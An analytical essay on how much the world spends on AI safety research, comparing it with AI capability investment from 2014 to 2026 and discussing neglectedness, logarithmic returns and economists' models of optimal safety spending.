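To apply the definition, staff at the Georgetown centre labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules based on keywords and other clues, such as the year of publication, and kept a rule only if at least 74% of the articles it picked out were about AI safety in the staff's judgement. ETO used the rules to label a much larger set of articles, trained a classifier on that set, and ran the classifier on all the English-language AI articles in its database. The 74% threshold applies to the individual rules, not to the final count, but ETO acknowledges that the classifier produces some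 false positives.

ETO's count leaves out articles without an English title or abstract, which particularly affects the figures for China, and it cannot include research that companies do not publish. Semafor reported that 5% of American AI papers were about safety, compared with 1% of Chinese ones.

### Later counts

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, an increase of 312% over that period, and the share was again about 2%. The total is larger than in the original count partly because ETO must have added many articles for earlier years. Otherwise, replacing 2017 with 2023 would require about 17,000 articles in 2023, more than twice the number in 2022.

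The latest edition, described in ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, covers 2019 to 2024. It lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. For AI as a whole, it lists 459,932 articles with Chinese authors, or 25%, which implies about 1.84 million worldwide. Safety therefore accounts for about 3% of AI articles, compared with roughly 10% for AI in medicine.

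The rise from 2% to 3% may not be real. *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* explains that ETO removed one of its main sources, Web of Science, and changed how it assigns articles to fields. The American share of safety articles also fell from 40% in the original count to 21% in the latest one, a large change for two periods that overlap by four years.

Counts with a narrower definition show a much clearer increase. Using a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) since 2019, and leaving out general work on fairness, reliability and explainability, gives these results:

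| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, before NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% |

The model's input was only titles and abstracts, and authors now have more reason to mention safety there than they did in 2019. But a change in wording alone could hardly explain such a large increase.

Most of the recent papers came from outside the specialist AI safety organisations and funders. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with full text available had a known connection to one of them. Some connections are hard to detect, but lists of dedicated organisations now probably miss most of the safety research at these conferences. Leech had predicted that academia would do more safety work, and that this work might eventually far exceed the dedicated field's. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation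 of Academia in AI Safety* also predicted that academic-style safety research would become less neglected.

### From papers to research on severe risks

ETO counts a paper on biased credit scoring the same as a paper on deception by advanced AI. The credit scoring paper could prevent harm, but it would not count as AI safety in Farquhar's or McAleese's sense. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition that covers any research meant to reduce harm from AI, and find it in tension with how researchers and organisations in the field talk about their work.

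*Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) covered only alignment and collected 707 full-length preprints, alongside material from other sources. That is one preprint for every 42 articles in ETO's original count. The two collections do not cover exactly the same years, and the smaller one surely missed some papers, but the gap shows that the 2% share is a poor measure of work on severe risks.

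A paper count also doesn't measure quality. ETO's safety articles averaged 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, so the research was not obscure. But many citations may go to work with little bearing on severe risk. ETO includes research on explainability, for example, and a commenter on Leech's post who deployed AI models in hospitals thought that over 90% of explainability research did very little to reveal how models work inside.

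Paper counts are an even poorer guide to spending. A short theoretical paper counts the same as a paper on an experiment that requires training a large model, although the experiment may cost a hundred times as much.

### A broader count for 2016

ETO's published counts begin in 2017, so any broad estimate for 2016 requires some guesswork. ETO's *The state of global AI research* found that AI research as a whole more than doubled from 2017 to 2022, while safety research roughly quadrupled. If both grew steadily, safety's share was about 1.3% in 2017. If the number of academics grew as fast as the number of papers, Leech's figure of 90,000 for 2020 implies about 50,000 in 2016. At a 1.3% share, about 650 of them would have worked on safety as ETO defines it.

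The table adds academic research to Farquhar's total of $6.6 million. It uses the same illustrative overlaps as above and an assumed cost of $100,000 per researcher. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Academic research added | Equivalent researchers | Cost | World total for 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 6.6 |
| Long-term relevant safety research, discounted by 80% | 26 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
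| The same, with overlapping capabilities research | 106 | 10.6 | 17.2 |
| Long-term relevant safety research, no discount | 130 | 13.0 | 19.6 |
| All safety research in ETO's sense | 650 | 65.0 | 71.6 |

These totals are rough. The costs are too high because professors also spend time teaching, and the table leaves out unpublished work at companies. It also counts a little money twice, since many of FLI's grantees were academics who already worked in these fields.

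With Leech's discount, the 2016 total rises to between $9 million and $17 million. That is still a small amount, but it makes the claim that the world spent "well under $10 million a year" doubtful. With ETO's definition and no discount, the claim is wrong by a factor of at least seven. The claim holds only for research aimed at the risks from very advanced AI, which is what 80,000 Hours meant.

Very little of the $65 million in the last row would have gone to such research. The comparison of the two collections of papers suggests that one in 42 of the 650 academics worked on alignment, which would be about 15 people at a cost of $1.5 million. Farquhar's figure for technical research at universities that year was $1.2 million.

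## Comparing safety spending with spending on AI capabilities

The world spent far more on making AI more capable in 2016 than on AI safety, whether safety spending was $6.6 million or $17 million. The ratio ranges from about 10 to 1 to about 5,000 to 1, depending mainly on what one counts as capability spending.

According to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*, last updated in February 2017, AI startups around the world sold about $5 billion of equity in 2016, an amount that had been growing by around 50% a year. AI Impacts also reports that the NSF expected to spend $194.9 million that year on its Information and Intelligent Systems division, which funds academic research on AI. The startup figure is about 760 times Farquhar's $6.56 million for safety, and the NSF figure is about 30 times as large.

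The NSF division also funds work on information management and on how people use computers. AI Impacts quotes a 2014 calculation by Muehlhauser and Sinick, who assumed that a third of the division's money went to Robust Intelligence, the programme closest to AI. A third would have been $65 million in 2016, about 10 times safety spending.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the highest figure for 2016, $33.82 billion. This total combines private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings.

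| Capability spending in 2016 | Amount | Ratio to safety |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the NSF division | $65 million | 10 to 1 |
| The whole NSF division | $194.9 million | 30 to 1 |
| Equity deals with AI startups | $5 billion | 760 to 1 |
| All corporate investment in AI | $33.82 billion | 5,200 to 1 |

None of these amounts measures spending on the research that made AI more capable in 2016. The NSF figure covers one agency in one country. The startup figure uses data from CB Insights' *Artificial Intelligence Funding Trends* (2016), which includes companies that apply AI to healthcare, advertising or finance. The corporate total includes acquisitions, where much of the money goes to a company's previous owners.

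The corporate total also has a large gap. Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* excludes publicly traded companies, internal research budgets, capital spending and public funding, so it misses what Google, Facebook and Microsoft spent on their own laboratories. The Economist's *Google leads in the race to dominate artificial intelligence* (2017) said it was difficult to separate such companies' AI investments from their other investments.

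OpenAI is an exception because it was a nonprofit with public accounts. Farquhar attributed 4% of its 2016 spending to safety, so its ratio of other spending to safety spending was about 24 to 1. The ratio was probably higher at companies that were not founded partly for safety.

Even one data provider's figures can differ by a factor of ten. Vator's *VC funding for AI startups dipped 21 percent in 2015* (2016) reported CB Insights data showing $310 million invested in 54 deals in 2015. That count covered startups working primarily on AI technology, according to Emerj's *AI Funding Slowed (But Didn't Stall) in 2015*. A few months later, CB Insights counted nearly 400 deals for the same year under a broader definition. It later reported that investment had risen by about 60% to $5 billion in 2016, which implies about $3.1 billion for 2015. Investment in AI startups was therefore 95 times that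 year's safety spending on the narrow count and about 950 times on the broad one. Investment also fell in 2015 on the narrow count but reached a record on the broad one.

### The basis of "over 100 times"

In his 2017 profile, Wiblin claimed that "over 100 times" as much money went into speeding up AI as into safety, but he didn't state the amount spent on speeding it up. He used the same footnote for that claim and his remark that "billions are spent making AI more powerful", so he probably relied on one source for both. Even $2 billion would be more than 220 times his $9 million figure for safety, so "over 100 times" looks like a cautious lower bound.

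The available figures for 2017 mostly support the claim. The Economist cited $21.3 billion of AI-related mergers and acquisitions by early December, about 2,400 times safety spending. AI Impacts also lists a Pentagon plan to request $12 billion to $15 billion for AI weapons technology in its 2017 budget, at least 1,300 times safety spending. The claim fails only if the comparison is with something as narrow as the NSF division, which had requested $207 million for the year, or 23 times safety spending.

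80,000 Hours later updated the figure for safety spending but not the one for capabilities. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* compared about $50 million spent on the worst AI risks in 2020 with "billions" spent on capabilities. "Billions" is too vague to show whether safety spending had risen or fallen relative to capabilities spending since 2017. Two billion dollars would be 40 times the safety figure, while the corporate total for that year, $222 billion, was about 4,400 times as much.

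### The ratio since 2016

The table below uses the safety totals from earlier sections and includes Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2024. Capital spending is what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets. The ratios in brackets show how many dollars went to capabilities for each dollar spent on safety.

| Year | Safety | All corporate investment | Private investment only | Capital spending |
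|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | $19.0 billion (10,900) | – | – |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | $25.4 billion (7,800) | – | – |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | $33.8 billion (5,200) | – | – |
| 2017 | $9.09 million | $53.7 billion (5,900) | – | – |
| 2019 | $40 million | $103 billion (2,600) | – | – |
| 2020 | $50 million | $222 billion (4,400) | – | – |
| 2024 | $216 million | $253 billion (1,200) | $151 billion (700) | $250 billion (1,200) |
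| 2025 | $541 million | $582 billion (1,100) | $345 billion (640) | $410 billion (760) |
| 2026 (expected) | $1.78 billion | – | – | $730 billion (410) |

The safety column shows spending up to 2017 and mostly grants from 2024. Leaving out the companies' own teams makes the later ratios too high, while including money for future years makes them too low.

The capital spending figures are much firmer. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported Financial Times figures of $410 billion for 2025 and about $725 billion planned for 2026. By July the companies' plans had risen to between $720 billion and $745 billion. The top of that range fell to $740 billion in October, when Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because of delayed deliveries, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*.

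Fitzgerald put the four companies' spending from January to September at over $515 billion. The Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* gives a figure of $496.7 billion for the same months, up from $257.4 billion a year earlier. These totals differ by about 4%, while reasonable estimates of safety spending can easily differ by a factor of two.

But capital spending is a poor measure of research. The four companies use their data centres to train new models, but also to rent computing power to other firms, show advertisements, run social networks and answer customers' questions. If a tenth of the 2025 total went to research, which is purely an assumption, the amount would be $41 billion and the ratio about 76 to 1. The rest would still matter indirectly, since revenue from customers helps pay for the next generation of models.

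SpaceX has joined the four companies as a large builder. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that SpaceX planned $88.1 billion of investment in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027 for its Colossus data centres. Adding SpaceX would raise the 2026 ratio from 410 to about 460, although some of that investment presumably goes to rockets and satellites.

Adding the columns together would be a mistake because an investor's dollar can appear twice, first as private investment in an AI company and again as capital spending by the company that builds its data centres. For example, Stanford HAI lists a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI in 2025 and a $300 billion contract under which OpenAI will buy computing power from Oracle from 2027.

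### Which side grew faster

Between 2016 and 2025, spending on AI safety rose 82-fold, while corporate investment in AI rose 17-fold. Safety spending was equal to about 0.02% of corporate investment in 2016 and about 0.09% in 2025.

Safety spending also grew faster than capital spending. Alphabet's annual report for 2016 shows capital spending of $10.2 billion. The four companies' total for 2025 was 40 times that, but the other three were also building data centres in 2016, so the combined total must have grown less than 40-fold. If the forecasts for 2026 are right, safety's lead in growth will widen.

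Whether safety spending grew faster than startup funding depends on when grants are counted as spent. The $5 billion of equity deals in 2016 and the $345 billion of private investment in 2025 imply 69-fold growth in startup funding, slightly less than safety's 82-fold. But if grantees spend half their money in the year of the award and half in the next, safety spending in 2025 was about $380 million, or 58 times the 2016 figure, and startup funding grew faster. Both comparisons are shaky because the two investment figures come from different databases and startups take years to spend what they raise.

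On the research definition, safety spending may even have overtaken capabilities spending, but this comparison is too narrow to mean much. The NSF division's budget had grown by about 9% a year over two decades, and at that rate it would have reached roughly $420 million in 2025, less than the $541 million for safety. The first figure is a projection for part of one American agency, while the second covers safety donors worldwide. A comparison within one government's budget is fairer. The UK plans to spend nearly seven times as much on AI through its main research funder as on the AI Security Institute.

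Safety spending grew more slowly than corporate investment in some years. In 2017 corporate investment grew by 59%, while Farquhar forecast that safety spending would grow by 39%. The ratio of corporate investment to safety spending rose again between 2019 and 2020, when corporate investment more than doubled. In 2025 corporate investment grew by 130%, while Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding grew by 109%. The safety column grew by more than 109% that year, partly because its 2025 figure covers more funders.

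The gap in dollars widened between 2016 and 2025, although safety's share rose because it started from almost nothing. Annual corporate investment in AI grew by $548 billion over that period, while annual safety funding grew by $534 million. Corporate investment therefore grew by about $1,000 for every additional $1 of safety funding.

### Work that serves both sides

All these ratios assume that a dollar goes either to safety or to capabilities, but some work, such as training on human feedback, can serve both. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people watched pairs of short clips of an AI system's behaviour and chose the better one. A second model learned to predict these choices, and the researchers used its predictions as the reward for training the first system. The system could then learn a task that nobody had been able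 to specify with a formula.

This was safety research by any usual definition. Several of the researchers worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Wiblin used Paul Christiano as his example of someone tackling the technical problem of making AI safe. But the method also made AI much more useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI then used a similar method to train ChatGPT.

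The way one classifies such work can change a ratio several-fold. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on research, of which $5 million goes to work that only improves safety, $20 million to training on human feedback and $75 million to other capabilities research:

- With human feedback on the capability side, the ratio is 95 to 5, or 19 to 1.
- With the cost divided equally, it is 85 to 15, or about 6 to 1.
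- With human feedback on the safety side, it is 75 to 25, or 3 to 1.

The laboratory does the same research in each case. The most useful figure depends on the purpose of the comparison. A donor looking for neglected work should probably use the first figure, because a company has commercial reasons to pay for human feedback whatever donors do. Outside money is more likely to add something to the 5% that only improves safety. Someone estimating how much research goes into making AI systems behave as intended has better reason to include some of the human feedback work.

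One could also argue that some of this work harms safety. A method that makes a product reliable enough to sell attracts investment and may speed up the development of more dangerous systems. A defender could reply that companies would have found another way to make their products usable, perhaps one that paid less attention to what people want. Spending figures can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what would have happened without the research.

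### From a large ratio to neglect

A low ratio of safety spending to capability spending is persuasive evidence of neglect only if safety research needs to grow with capability spending. Much capability spending doesn't create that need. If a company doubles its data centres to serve twice as many customers with the same model, researchers don't have twice as many problems to solve. One published method for detecting deception can also help every laboratory, however much each has spent on its models.

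Other costs do grow, because researchers who study the largest models need enough computing power to run them, and more capable models may fail in ways that smaller ones never did. More customers also mean more misuse to watch for. Safety budgets therefore probably need to rise with the cost and capability of the leading models, but not with every dollar of investment in AI. This makes research budgets the right comparison, but companies mostly don't publish them. How much safety research would be enough is a separate question, which the economist Charles Jones has tried to answer with a model.

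Capability spending also matters because it may leave less time to solve the safety problem. Wiblin wrote in 2017 that increased investment had made the problem more urgent. Suppose that solving it takes 600 researcher-years and that dangerous systems are 20 years away, so 30 researchers would be enough. If extra investment brings those systems 10 years closer, the same work needs 60 researchers.

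However, adding more people may not make up for lost time. Wiblin suggested that the solution might require a series of insights that come one after another. If there were ten, and each took two years, 60 researchers would be no faster than 30, and a field with only 10 years would get halfway. Starting early would then have been the useful response to rising capability spending, which was one of his reasons for working on the problem in 2017. Slowing capability development would also help.

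Spending is only a rough guide to how much time remains. In Stanford HAI's series, corporate investment in AI fell from $361 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2023, the period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Someone watching only the ratio between safety and capabilities spending would have thought the pressure on safety researchers was easing while the technology was advancing quickly.

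### Proposals for a fixed share

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They would then spend at most twice as much on other AI research as on safety and ethical use. The proposal concerns research budgets, so it would not require companies' safety spending to match their spending on data centres.

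If OpenAI had devoted a third of its 2016 spending to safety, it would have spent $3.7 million instead of the $0.45 million in Farquhar's count, and the increase would have raised the world total for safety by half. Raising the share of safety staff at the four companies in Glass.ai's count from 3.4% to a third would take about 3,300 more people, three times as many as McAleese counted in the field. Companies could meet part of a one-third target by moving capabilities researchers to safety or by giving safety teams more computing power, but a sudden increase would probably pay for a good deal of weak research.

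With a fixed share, safety budgets would rise automatically with research budgets, and nobody would have to agree first on how much safety research is enough. If the rule applied to every company, none would fall behind competitors by following it. But a company that adopted it alone would have fewer people and chips for its next model, so a voluntary target is unlikely to last when competition is intense. OpenAI came closest to trying one when it promised computing power to its short-lived Superalignment team.

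The most serious difficulty is deciding what counts. "Safety and ethical use" covers much more than preventing severe harm, and a company could include its work on privacy, content filters and human feedback. In the $100 million example, the laboratory could go from 5% to 25% by reclassifying its human feedback work, and would then need to find only another $8 million or so to reach a third. The rule would need a narrow definition and outside auditors with access to the companies' accounts. Even then, a company that doubled its capabilities research would comply by doubling its safety research, whether or not that was enough to deal with the added risk.

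## What a spending total says about the value of the next dollar

A donor who knows how much the world spends on AI safety still needs to know what another dollar would achieve. The criteria of importance, tractability and neglectedness are meant to help with that. According to the reference article *ITN framework*, Karnofsky developed them around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford University worked out the quantitative version that 80,000 Hours uses in late 2014. It multiplies three ratios:

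*good done per extra dollar* = (*good done* ÷ *% of problem solved*) × (*% of problem solved* ÷ *% increase in resources*) × (*% increase in resources* ÷ *extra dollar*).

The first ratio is importance, the second is tractability and the third is neglectedness. The percentages cancel out, so the formula is true by definition. It is useful because people may find it easier to estimate the three ratios than to guess the value of a dollar directly.

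Of the three factors, only neglectedness depends just on spending. If a field has resources *R*, one more dollar increases them by a fraction of 1/*R*. An extra $100,000 is a 1% increase for a field with $10 million and a 0.1% increase for a field with $100 million.

### Logarithmic returns

Suppose that a 1% increase in resources always solves the same share of the problem, however large the field already is. The value of an extra dollar is then *k*/*R*, where *k* combines importance and tractability. Adding up these values as the field grows gives the total benefit:

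*B* = *k* ln *R* + constant.

In a logarithmic model of returns, each doubling of resources adds the same benefit, so progress that costs $10 million at first costs $100 million once the field is ten times larger. Anyone who treats tractability as fixed while spending rises is implicitly using this model.

In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that many research fields behave roughly like this. He assumed that a field contains many separate problems, some of them thousands of times harder than others, and that the hard ones are no more valuable on average than the easy ones. If about as many problems cost around $1 million as cost around $10 million, solving either group brings the same benefit, but solving the second costs ten times as much. He also assumed that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest, because such a discovery would make progress jump.

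The philosopher Nicholas Rescher inferred the same law from the history of science in 1978. He observed that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Cotton-Barratt gives new drugs as another example. The number approved each year in the United States has risen roughly linearly while resources have grown exponentially, though he accepts that the shortage of easy discoveries may not be the only reason.

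With Farquhar's total of $6.56 million for 2016, an extra $1 million adds *k* × ln(7.56/6.56), or 0.142*k*. With McAleese's total of $111.2 million for 2024, it adds *k* × ln(112.2/111.2), or 0.009*k*. If nothing else changed, the extra million therefore did about 16 times as much good in 2016 as in 2024. The table repeats the calculation for the other totals.

| Year compared with 2016 | Total | How many times more an extra $1 million did in 2016 |
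|---|---|---|
| 2024, McAleese's count | $111.2 million | 16 |
| 2024, with Coefficient Giving's own figure | $216 million | 31 |
| 2025 | $541 million | 77 |
| 2026 (expected) | $1.78 billion | 250 |

Other things also changed. Someone who has raised their estimate of the risk from 2% to 8% since 2016, and who thinks research methods have become four times as productive, would value an extra million equally in 2016 and 2024. But a higher risk estimate can offset only limited growth in spending, because someone who already put the risk at 10% in 2016 can raise it tenfold at most. Higher risk estimates and more productive research may also work against each other, because one reason to raise the estimate is that the problem has turned out to be harder to solve.

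### The scores from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours converts the three ratios into scores, with two points for every factor of ten, so that people can add them instead of multiplying. For neglectedness, it uses either money or staff, whichever gives the lower score:

| Score | Annual spending | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | $100,000 or less | 1 or fewer |
| 10 | $1 million | 10 |
| 8 | $10 million | 100 |
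| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 |
| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 |
| 2 | $10 billion | 100,000 |
| 0 | $100 billion | 1 million |

80,000 Hours (2017) also changed its definition of tractability, which it calls solvability. It had previously scored solvability qualitatively, but now it based the score on the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. A score of 8 means all of the problem, 6 means 10% and 4 means 1%.

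Wiblin gave AI safety 15 out of 16 for scale, 4 out of 8 for solvability, and 8 out of 12 for neglectedness, the last based on $10 million of annual funding. The solvability score reflected his estimate that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%. A scale score of 15 is equivalent to removing an extinction risk of about 3%. On these figures, doubling a field of 100 people would reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points, or 0.0003 percentage points for each extra person. 80,000 Hours warns that such conversions are extremely approximate and prefers to use the scores only for comparing problems.

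On the same scale, AI safety scored 8.4 for neglectedness in 2016 and 5.9 in 2024. The 2024 score is the same whether it is based on McAleese's $111 million or his later count of 1,100 people. The $1.78 billion expected for 2026 would lower the score to 3.5. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is more pressing than another only when their total scores differ by at least four points. By that standard, the 2.5-point drop from 2016 to 2024 was too small to change AI safety's ranking with much confidence, but the expected 4.9-point drop from 2016 to 2026 could change it if the other two scores stayed the same.

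Some academic research helps with AI safety without being aimed at it. 80,000 Hours leaves this indirect work out of the spending total and accounts for it in the solvability score instead. If university researchers have already tried many of the promising ideas, doubling the dedicated field will solve less of the problem. Adding the indirect work to the spending total and also lowering the solvability score would count it twice.

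### Where the logarithmic model may fail

Cotton-Barratt expected the model to be least accurate at the beginning and end of a field's life. He cites a paper in which Roland Wagner-Döbler counted first-rate contributors to scientific fields. Their number grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. If AI safety had square-root returns throughout, an extra $1 million would have done only 4 times as much in 2016 as in 2024, instead of the 16 times implied by logarithmic returns.

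The return on each extra dollar can even rise at first. Raising spending on a new vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would hardly improve the chance of ending a pandemic, because neither amount pays for trials, factories and distribution. A safety project may likewise need a minimum number of researchers, or enough computing power to study a large model, before it produces anything. Small early grants can still be worthwhile if they show which approaches work or lead others to fund the rest.

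How researchers choose their problems also matters, though probably less. Cotton-Barratt simulated a field with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, in which researchers split their effort equally among the unsolved problems. Doubling the resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units reduced the marginal value by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 in the logarithmic model. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. The difference arises because the simulated researchers run out of problems, and he doubted that it was realistic because research usually raises new questions.

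The argument also depends on later spending, which is a more important difficulty. Cotton-Barratt's law is about everything invested in a field, while 80,000 Hours mainly scores a single year's spending. With missing years filled in by linear interpolation, AI safety spending adds up to about $12 million for 2014 to 2016 and $2.8 billion for 2014 to 2026. An extra $1 million in 2016 was a large addition to what the field had received by then, but it increases the total to the end of 2026 by less than 0.04%, the same as an extra $1 million in 2026.

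If all that matters is how much research is completed before dangerous systems arrive, early money has no advantage just because the field was small. It does have an advantage if early work trains people, attracts other donors or produces results that later researchers build on. Later money has a different advantage, because researchers can study systems closer to the dangerous ones. A donor in 2016 who expected the field to grow quickly should have based the case for giving then on the benefits of starting early, which the 16-fold difference in annual totals measured poorly.

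A problem may be neglected because it is intractable, so 80,000 Hours treats neglect as a good sign only when others ignore the problem for bad reasons. It thinks society gives too little weight to future generations, which would be a bad reason to ignore extinction risks. But in its own example of ageing, few institutions try to prevent the causes partly because many scientists consider the problem very hard. If doubling the effort on AI safety reduces the risk by 0.1% instead of the 1% that Wiblin assumed, each dollar does a tenth as much good, the same drop as if the field were ten times larger.

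The quality of spending is hard to account for in a total. In the discussion of *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?* (Rockwell, 2023), Linch interpreted an 80,000 Hours estimate as tens of millions of "quality-adjusted" dollars. Thomas Larsen wasn't sure what the adjustment meant and estimated unadjusted spending in 2022 at about $200 million, much of which he thought might have been very ineffective.

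If only a fifth of a field's money does anything useful, its effective total is a fifth as large, and an extra useful dollar is worth five times as much. But an average extra dollar has only a one-in-five chance of being useful, so the two effects cancel. Waste therefore makes giving more valuable only for donors who can choose better projects than the average donor does.

### Objections to neglectedness as a criterion

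The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that effective altruists value neglectedness highly with very little justification, and that 80,000 Hours gives it too much weight. Other critics want to drop neglectedness as a separate criterion and define tractability as the progress made by an extra dollar, which depends on many things besides current spending. A small field with no promising projects would then get no credit for being small.

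Defenders of neglectedness reply that nobody can directly estimate the value of an extra dollar. An expert may, however, have some idea of how much doubling the research would achieve, and dividing that by current spending gives a value per dollar. This seems right for AI safety, where experiments can't yet measure how much risk a grant removes. But it means neglectedness is useful only for converting the expert's estimate. If that estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, the value per dollar will be too, even if the spending total is accurate.

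Wiblin's point about easy discoveries in a new field belongs under solvability, because it is a reason to think a doubling of resources would achieve a lot. Someone who raises both the solvability and neglectedness scores because the field is new counts the same advantage twice. The definition based on a doubling reduces this risk, but the size of the field can still influence people's guesses.

Narrow definitions can also make a problem look more neglected than it is. Spending on strategy and governance was only $1.5 million in Farquhar's count for 2016, so an extra $1 million would have been a much larger percentage increase there than in the field as a whole. But solving only the strategic questions would remove less of the risk. 80,000 Hours therefore tells people to use the same definition when they score a problem's scale and its neglectedness.

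### Charles Jones's estimate of optimal spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones calculates how much would be worth spending. He notes that American regulators value preventing one death at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000, which is more than the annual GDP per person of about $85,000. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

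In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. If the person spends *x*, the chance of extinction is

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*αx*).

Here *δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and *α* is how effective the spending is. Jones's main assumptions are:

- The risk is 1%, and it either happens or doesn't after ten years.
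- Spending could remove at most half of it.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million today, or about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year. Jones reduces this for the years that pass before the danger arrives.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The person increases spending until another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the reduction in risk that the dollar would buy. With these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows the results when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

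| Changed assumption | Optimal annual spending (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which he drew most of these values at random, with a risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of runs. In 33% of runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. When he allowed the risk to be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

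The main result looks too high by Jones's own figures. At $10 million a life, removing half of a 1% risk is worth at most $50,000 per person, or about 6% of GDP a year for ten years. Yet the model's recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, about $134,000 per person over the ten years, for a reduction in risk worth only about $33,000. The likely reason, at least in the March 2025 version, is that the equations use ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk but only one year's to calculate the cost.

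If the cost covers all ten years, optimal spending is zero in every row of the table except the last, where it is about 5% of GDP. For someone who ignores future generations, spending is then worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4% or the work is more effective than Jones assumed. With a risk of 5%, optimal spending would be about 8% of GDP. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so his conclusion that large spending can be justified may still hold. But it probably doesn't hold for the 1% risk that makes the argument seem so cautious.

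### Other economists' views

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. They find that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to avoid extinction after AI takes over most important decisions, even if the risk were low. The planner might prefer not to develop such AI at all if the risk could not be reduced to zero. That preference can disappear if extra wealth can improve people's lives without limit, because a small chance of enormous wealth could then outweigh the risk. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) notes that work such as Jones's assumes misaligned superintelligence will harm humans.

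The economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepted that society should invest significantly more, but questioned whether countries would. She compared AI with asteroids, which also endanger everyone. She generously estimated that the United States had spent $3 billion on asteroid defence and had reduced the chance of losing its population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. That amounts to about 4,100 lives saved on average, at around $0.75 million each. If Jones's main case used this value of a life, optimal spending would be zero even with his original accounting.

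Low spending on asteroids may just be another mistake, and Chevalier suggests that the public finds such small probabilities hard to understand. She also blames free-riding, since a country that pays for protection gets only part of the benefit. Free-riding could keep AI safety underfunded for a long time even if every government agreed with Jones.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, was more doubtful about what the money would buy. In his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, he observed that the costs of fighting Covid-19 were well defined, while it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would involve. Most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how quickly companies develop AI, which Jones's model does not include. Lashkari put American spending on climate change at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP, so even the low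 end of Jones's recommendations would mean spending about as much on AI safety.

### From a funding gap to a grant

Two comparisons of actual and optimal spending found a large gap. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a New York Times article, calculated that McAleese's total of just over $100 million was 0.03% of what the United States would spend if it spent 1% of its GDP. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, calculated that the United States should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much as the world did. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) The upper figure is meant to equal 8% of GDP but is closer to 5%.

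The gap has narrowed since then. Gilson (2026), in an interview with Jones for Stanford's business school, put 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion. That is still over 170 times the $1.78 billion expected worldwide for 2026.

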